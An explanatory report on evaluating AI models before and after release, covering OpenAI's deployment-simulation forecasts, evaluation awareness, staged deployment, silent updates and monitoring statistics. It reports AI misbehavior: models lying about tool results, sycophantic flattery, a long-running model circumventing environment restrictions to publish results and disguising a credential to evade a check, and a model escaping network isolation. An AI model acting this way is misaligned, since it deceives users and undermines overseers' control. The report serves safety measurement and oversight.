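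1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the list.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehavior, have another model grade the replies, and count. The share of replies with a given misbehavior is the forecast.
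5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI automatically removed identifying information first. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer interface and Codex. The forecasts cover ordinary ChatGPT use, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model can't assume they apply to that agent.

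The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Each forecast used conversations from the previous model, so the team could forecast only three of the four models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The published accuracy figures for GPT-5.4 are based on the April forecasts. Nobody could have fitted these to the results, but the team did not make them entirely before release.

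### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer will first want to know whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a standard test in OpenAI's system cards that uses real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the content categories, so there were 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

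The gap between 92% and 54% depends on few cases, and extremism accounts for much of it. On the extremism prompts, the standard test showed no difference between any two successive models, so it counted as wrong three times. This is a weakness, since a test that every model passes can't show a change. But it affects only one category, and without extremism the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10. Both percentages also cover only rates that changed a lot, and a developer doesn't know before release which those will be. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the standard test in 16 (59%).

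Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
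| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools (first row). This behavior became more than three times as common, and the simulation forecast almost exactly that increase. It did worst on calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low and implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the behavior tripled.

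OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, however, nine of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low.

The safety margin for such a forecast should therefore be a multiplier. The model is acceptable if the forecast, multiplied by the largest factor by which it might be too low, is still below the unacceptable rate. A factor of 4 would have been enough for 19 of the 20 categories, but not for calculator hacking. One release is too little data to settle on a value.

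The simulation did not clearly beat the much simpler forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. By the team's registered scoring rule, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). The old rate is hard to improve on when a category's rate changes little, but the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

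The simulation did better than the standard test in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the results. The original forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made before release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the users and the model the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had imitated the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different serving software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch it has since corrected. If so, this mismatch, which most readers of a system card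 would ignore, led to an error of more than tenfold in at least one rate.

The audit in step 3 has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment that the team knew of in these ChatGPT conversations. A retrospective test showed that auditing simulated replies would have found it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the audit would find something rarer.

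### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its good score won't carry over to real use.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, according to OpenAI. The conversations it wrongly classified as evaluations mostly involved users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

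GPT-5.2 rated simulated conversations as no more test-like than real ones, which removes one reason the forecasts might differ from real behavior. The standard tests were often recognizable as tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a typical test name.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, so the team also examined the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally, which researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

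Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, whereas people usually worry that models behave better when they notice a test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether agents respect warnings, the real cases came from anonymized Codex records, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

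The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they guessed it was about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A model that expects such an attack has a reason to ignore a warning it comes across, which is the wrong response in this test.

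Hsu and Arnesen tested this in an experiment. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose and telling it a wrong one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The comparison with real use is less certain because the test cases were only approximately matched to real ones.

Evaluation awareness biases old safety scores in an unknown direction, so a report that a model often detected it was being tested doesn't justify assuming that the deployed system behaves worse. It would be more useful to know what purpose the model inferred for the test.

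### What replayed conversations leave out

The replayed messages come from people who were using the old model. They may ask a more capable model for different things, especially if it has new tools. Williams and colleagues tested whether outside auditors could use the method without OpenAI's private data, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The results give some idea of how much a poor match matters. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

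This is a surprisingly small loss, since the WildChat conversations are older and come from people who got free access in return for sharing them. Outside auditors can therefore make rough forecasts for chat. But all the forecasts were for chat models in the same series. According to the study, the results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do or has access to.

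Even an accurate forecast may not stay accurate. The team checked its GPT-5.4 forecasts against conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. In earlier deployments, the rates typically varied more while a single model was in service than between models, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings. Developers therefore still need to monitor the product after release.

The simulation also covers only one reply. The old model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would react to the new model or how a problem might develop over several exchanges. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates, which is somewhat reassuring for chat but much less so for an agent that works for days.

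Agents raise a further difficulty because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses in an experiment using about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. The imitating model received the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

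To check the realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. However, the team had refined the simulation over several rounds against a judge of this kind, and a newer model may detect more differences. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the conversation is real, and that models get better at spotting tests with each generation.

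Rare harms are the hardest to predict. OpenAI puts the lowest rate its method can detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The study drew about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models, so a misbehavior at that rate would appear about once per sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about ten times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing that failure, and a 95% chance requires about 30 million.

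Developers need to search for rare failures rather than wait for them to turn up in a random sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as a separate method from deployment simulation. Infobae describes adversarial auditing as giving auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for faults. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials or fabricated records. Such an audit shows that a failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

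### The long-running model of July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its environment's restrictions, then published the results. In another case, the model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions when an automated check blocked it, so it disguised a credential to get past the check.

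Earlier models had usually stopped when they met such restrictions. In the publishing task, they couldn't find a way out and gave up. Their better record therefore came at least partly from a lack of persistence and skill, so it could not carry over to a model with more of both. A propensity result can become outdated this way even if the new model is no more inclined to break rules than the old one.

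OpenAI also found that each step in a long run could look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole was not. An evaluation that grades single actions, or stops after a few minutes, would miss this.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new adversarial tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, because forgetting them had been one of the problems. A new system monitors the entire session and can pause it until the user reviews what happened.

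Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then allowed limited internal use again and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks.

OpenAI gives no rates for any of this and notes that a replayed model may not attempt the same thing twice. Like regression tests for jailbreaks, tests based on known incidents provide little information about new kinds of failure. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behavior in use, which is the right thing to check, but outsiders can't judge the size of the effect.

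### Staged deployment as a test

Limited internal use is a form of evaluation with real tasks and tools instead of simulated ones. More use gives stronger evidence. If 3,000 monitored sessions pass without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000 sessions. With a million sessions a day after public release, a failure rate at that limit would mean 1,000 serious failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches every serious failure and that the public will use the model as employees do.

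Widening access in steps lets a company lower its upper estimate of how often the system causes harm before more people are exposed to it. But each step has to last long enough to produce the evidence needed for the next, and people outside the company need to know which version was used in each step.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages with different protections. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

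A model can cause harm during internal use, before its release. Employees can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages, code and company infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November document. OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment at this stage, along with system safeguards and real-time monitoring, so the alignment tests have to come before internal access.

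Problems can also start before anyone uses the model. On 20 September 2026, a research model still in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI had described full safety cases as something to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to anticipate. By November, according to IT之家, it was introducing a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence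 of alignment throughout training, and it accepted that this would slow releases.

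## Detecting unannounced changes after release

A test result that is accurate when a product launches can be wrong a month later, because developers and the companies that host their models keep changing the configuration after release. A change they don't tell users about is called a silent update.

### What can change under an unchanged name

At least six things can change while the product keeps its name:

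- The weights change when the developer trains the model further. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch in May 2024.
- The operator can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, as xAI did with Grok.
- Routing software decides which server or model answers each request, and it can start sending some requests elsewhere.
- The developer can lower the default reasoning effort, so that the model thinks less unless the user changes the setting.
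- A host can store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or a server can run part of the calculation at a different precision.
- A bug in the serving software can spoil answers even when the weights and prompt are the same as before.

Programmers can often request a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name that may later point to newer weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) write in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a dated name signals that the provider will keep serving the same model, but that users have no practical way to check this.

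By using a dated identifier, the developer therefore commits to keeping the weights the same. The hardware, the serving software and any filters around the model can still change. The identifier also gives little information about a product such as ChatGPT or a coding agent, because the developer sets that product's system prompt, scaffold and default effort separately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

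On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a noticeably more sycophantic version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday, 27 April. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a revised prompt.

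The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately therefore did not establish how large their combined effect could be.

OpenAI had tested the combined update too. Its offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to go by the users' reactions.

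None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. A model could therefore become much more sycophantic and still pass them all. The A/B test was probably misleading about sycophancy, because users tend to approve of flattery.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively. It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to explain even small updates.

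### Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025

Three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic had not meant to change the models. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Started | Fix or reversal | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | From 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
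| Wrong tokens in the output, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug in the selection of tokens | Late August | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

The compiler bug shows how numerical precision can affect a model's answer. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks from the most likely ones. Some of these operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most likely token was sometimes excluded. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem since December 2024. In August it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

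Misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If misrouted requests failed 50% of the time and the rest 5%, the overall failure rate would have been 5.4% at first, which an ordinary test could not distinguish from 5%, and 12.2% in the worst hour.

The fault also affected users unevenly, which averages hid. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to reach the same server again. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting also varied by provider. On Amazon Bedrock it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so an evaluator testing there would have learned almost nothing about the fault on Anthropic's own API.

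Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the company relied too much on noisy tests. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users had been complaining since early August. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. The full account followed on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared. Researchers who benchmarked Sonnet 4 in August could not have known then that a fault might have affected their results.

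### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking could make the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
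- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system-prompt instruction to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls within 25. Together with other prompt changes, this hurt coding quality, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

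This case is more instructive than the other two because all three changes had passed Anthropic's checks, each for a different reason. The evaluations of medium effort showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. They were not really wrong, but Anthropic misjudged whether users cared more about intelligence or speed. Anthropic had also announced this change by explaining the new default in the program, but most users kept the setting.

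The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions resumed after a break, so a benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

Several weeks of testing had shown no regression from the prompt instruction. Anthropic found the regression only later, when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

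The changes started and ended on different dates and affected different parts of the traffic, so together the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. In both of its cases, complaints were the first sign of trouble but were too vague to identify a cause.

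None of the three changes affected the API, so results from testing Opus 4.6 there in late March would have been misleading about Claude Code. A dated model identifier would not have revealed the difference. Recording Claude Code's version number would have helped, since Anthropic delivered at least two of the fixes in numbered releases.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more employees use the public version. It also plans a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce quality.

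### Inferring a change from the answers

Outsiders usually can't see a system's configuration, so they have to infer changes from its answers. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and widely discussed attempt, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy at recognising prime numbers by 24.4% in the March version but lowered it by 0.1% in the June version.

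Critics objected that part of the measured drift came from changes in answer format. For instance, a scoring program that runs the model's output exactly as returned will fail correct code if the model has wrapped it in formatting marks. Such a change can break a customer's software, but it doesn't show that the model has become less able. The study also compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it measured the effect of a disclosed update rather than an unannounced one.

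Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid scoring altogether. They ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same system. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose prompts that represent the task. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect reference answers, about ten per prompt. For an open-weight model, these come from the published weights. For a closed model, they can come from the same API at an earlier date.
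3. Collect as many answers from the API under test, with the same settings.
4. Compare every pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token.
5. Calculate the average similarity within the reference set (r), within the API's set (q) and between the two sets (x), and combine them as D = r + q − 2x.
6. Shuffle the answers randomly between the two sets, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which D is at least as large as it was for the real sets.

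If the two systems are the same, answers from different systems resemble each other as much as answers from the same system do, and D is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API answers match at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer match at 11. Then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4, and the shuffles show how often chance alone produces a value that large.

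Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by quantizing them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%, so the test typically detected a real change about three times in four. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could also use continuations of Wikipedia text to detect fine-tuning on computer code, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning affects behavior outside the subject of the training data.

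They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and eleven failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of the smallest model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

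An endpoint can fail the equality test without giving worse answers. On a set of coding tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. A failed test shows that c′ is not c but does not measure m(c′) − m(c), so it is a reason to rerun an old evaluation.

### When a provider hides the substitution

A company that serves a cheaper model than it advertises has a reason to avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well various tests, including Gao's, work when a company tries to evade them.

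Tests that use only the text of a model's answers were poor at detecting quantization. Trained classifiers had told different models apart in earlier work, but they were only about 50% accurate, no better than chance, at telling the original model's answers from a quantized copy's. Benchmarks were hardly better, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Gao's test detected 8-bit quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, so its median power of 77.4% is too optimistic for some models.

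A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. When 20% of answers came from a compressed copy of a larger model, the equality test flagged a change no more often than it would by chance. Anthropic's misrouting accidentally produced a similar mixture, usually with a much smaller share of misrouted requests. A provider can defeat a fixed benchmark even more easily by recognising its questions and sending them to the genuine model.

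More access allows stronger tests. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model, then checks where the API's tokens rank among the local model's probabilities. This requires a trusted copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. Even with the weights, checking for identical output isn't practical. Cai and colleagues set two models to choose the most probable token every time, and in 100 queries the output from commercial services never exactly matched the output from the researchers' own copies.

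They consider trusted execution environments the most robust solution. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove to an outsider which software and weights are running. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it, and users then have to trust the maker of the hardware.

### Checking many endpoints every hour

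Because these audits are too expensive to repeat every hour, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for a much cheaper signal. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded these values for the first token of the reply. The values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests. At GPT-4.1's price, this costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

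The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to share details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change over a combined 6.9 years of observation. This is good evidence that the dated identifiers among them are stable, but it does not rule out rare changes. With no changes observed, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/6.9, or 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The method also did not flag small shifts. It did flag a change in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure, so a result from one host may not hold for the same model on another.

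Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore present a test that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of them.

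Finding such prompts only requires sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For each of 53 endpoints, the researchers sampled up to five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times a day for 23 days. Eight endpoints changed persistently. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. Even a model name with a version number can come to refer to different weights, and for a customer who doesn't read the changelog, the change is effectively unannounced.

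Both methods can signal that something has changed, but they can't replace an evaluation. A harmless server upgrade triggers them as readily as new weights do, and their results don't distinguish the two. They may also miss changes that don't affect the first token, and they would not detect a bug like the one in Claude Code, which appeared only in resumed sessions.

### How many prompts a check needs

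To find out whether a particular behavior has changed, someone has to run the relevant test on both versions. Let p₁ be the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts per version. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 prompts per version. For a rise from 5% to 6%, it gives more than 8,000.

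Showing that nothing important has changed usually takes more. Suppose that both versions really pass 90% of the time, and the tester wants an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within a margin δ of 2 points. The required number is

n = 8.57 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²,

where p is the pass rate and 8.57 is (1.645 + 1.282)². This comes to 8.57 × 0.18/0.0004, or about 3,860 prompts per version. The narrow margin accounts for most of this, since a margin of 5 points would need only about 620. If the true rates differ even slightly, the number rises.

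For rare, serious failures, a tester may want only an upper limit on the failure rate. If none of 300 runs fails, the 95% upper limit is about 1%, by the 3/n rule used earlier. A fault in 0.8% of requests, like Anthropic's misrouting in its early weeks, would affect only two or three of those runs, and the model might recover in each.

All of these numbers assume that the prompts are independent draws from the kind of use that matters, and that the grader and settings stay the same. Running 43 prompts ten times each gives less information than running 430 different prompts once if repeated runs of the same prompt are correlated. With k runs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, n total runs are equivalent to n/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 430 runs are equivalent to about 116. Sticky routing causes the same problem, because one faulty server may answer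 a whole session or none of it. Testers should spread their requests over different accounts, sessions and times of day.

Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose that after an update, 6% of all prompts change from pass to fail and 1% change from fail to pass. The failure rate again rises by 5 points, but a paired test, which uses only the prompts whose result changed, needs about 220 prompts instead of 430.

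### False alarms from repeated checks

A team that checks a product every day at the 5% significance level will get about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if nothing changes. Checking ten behaviors separately would give about 180. If every check uses the same baseline answers, the expected number stays the same, but the alarms will tend to cluster, because an unrepresentative baseline raises the chance of a false alarm on every later day.

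A 5% significance level would produce too many false alarms at the scale of the log-probability study. Hourly comparisons on 189 endpoints make 4,536 tests a day, which would produce about 227 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues instead flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. This keeps false alarms rare but misses small changes.

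A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues applied it across their three sets of prompts. For a year of daily checks, the significance level for each check would be 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. Detecting the rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power would then require about 1,190 prompts per version every day.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is usually a better choice for daily monitoring because it combines evidence from successive days. Let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which today's failure rate exceeds its normal level. The team updates a running total,

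Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5),

and investigates when the total passes 5. One bad day rarely sets off the alarm, and ordinary days bring the total back towards zero. With normally distributed data, these settings give one false alarm in roughly 930 days.

With 100 prompts a day and a normal failure rate of 5%, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. A rise to 10% is a shift of 2.3 standard deviations, which adds about 1.8 to the total each day, so the alarm usually comes within three or four days. False alarms will occur more often than once every 930 days on average, because counts of about five failures a day are not quite normally distributed. The team also needs a long, stable period to estimate the normal rate, because any error in that estimate enters the total again every day.

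## Deciding when to evaluate again

Re-evaluation triggers are stated conditions under which a developer must test again. The largest developers have written them into their safety policies, and the EU's code of practice contains others. An alarm on a monitoring chart also gives a team a reason to look at a product again, but it doesn't oblige the developer to do anything.

Anyone using an old result needs to know these triggers to interpret a model update that comes without new test results. The developer may have tested the update and found nothing worth reporting, or it may have decided that no trigger applied.

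The policies cover only very serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The sycophantic GPT-4o and Grok's antisemitic posts fell far below that level, so a customer worried about such failures can't rely on the developer's triggers.

### Compute and calendar triggers at Anthropic

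The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. Anthropic also had to build a buffer into the tests, so that a model that passed would still need about six times its effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

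If a model passes with a sixfold compute margin and Anthropic tests again after a fourfold increase, a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 still separates the model from the dangerous level. The three-month trigger was for better fine-tuning and tools, which can improve a model without another large training run.

Anthropic did not fully follow this policy in its first year. In a review of that year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It used the time to improve elicitation, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one subject to establish the sixfold buffer, and it acknowledged that its methods couldn't confidently predict one.

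A three-day delay matters little if the buffer lasts for months. The missing buffer was the more serious problem, because without one, nobody could know how long a delay was safe. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still used numerical triggers for re-evaluation: a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. In 2024, Google DeepMind initially aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Neither company's 2026 policy specifies how large an increase in compute should trigger re-evaluation.

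### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's models that were publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

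A new release doesn't require a new Risk Report. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis between reports in two cases:

- It publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

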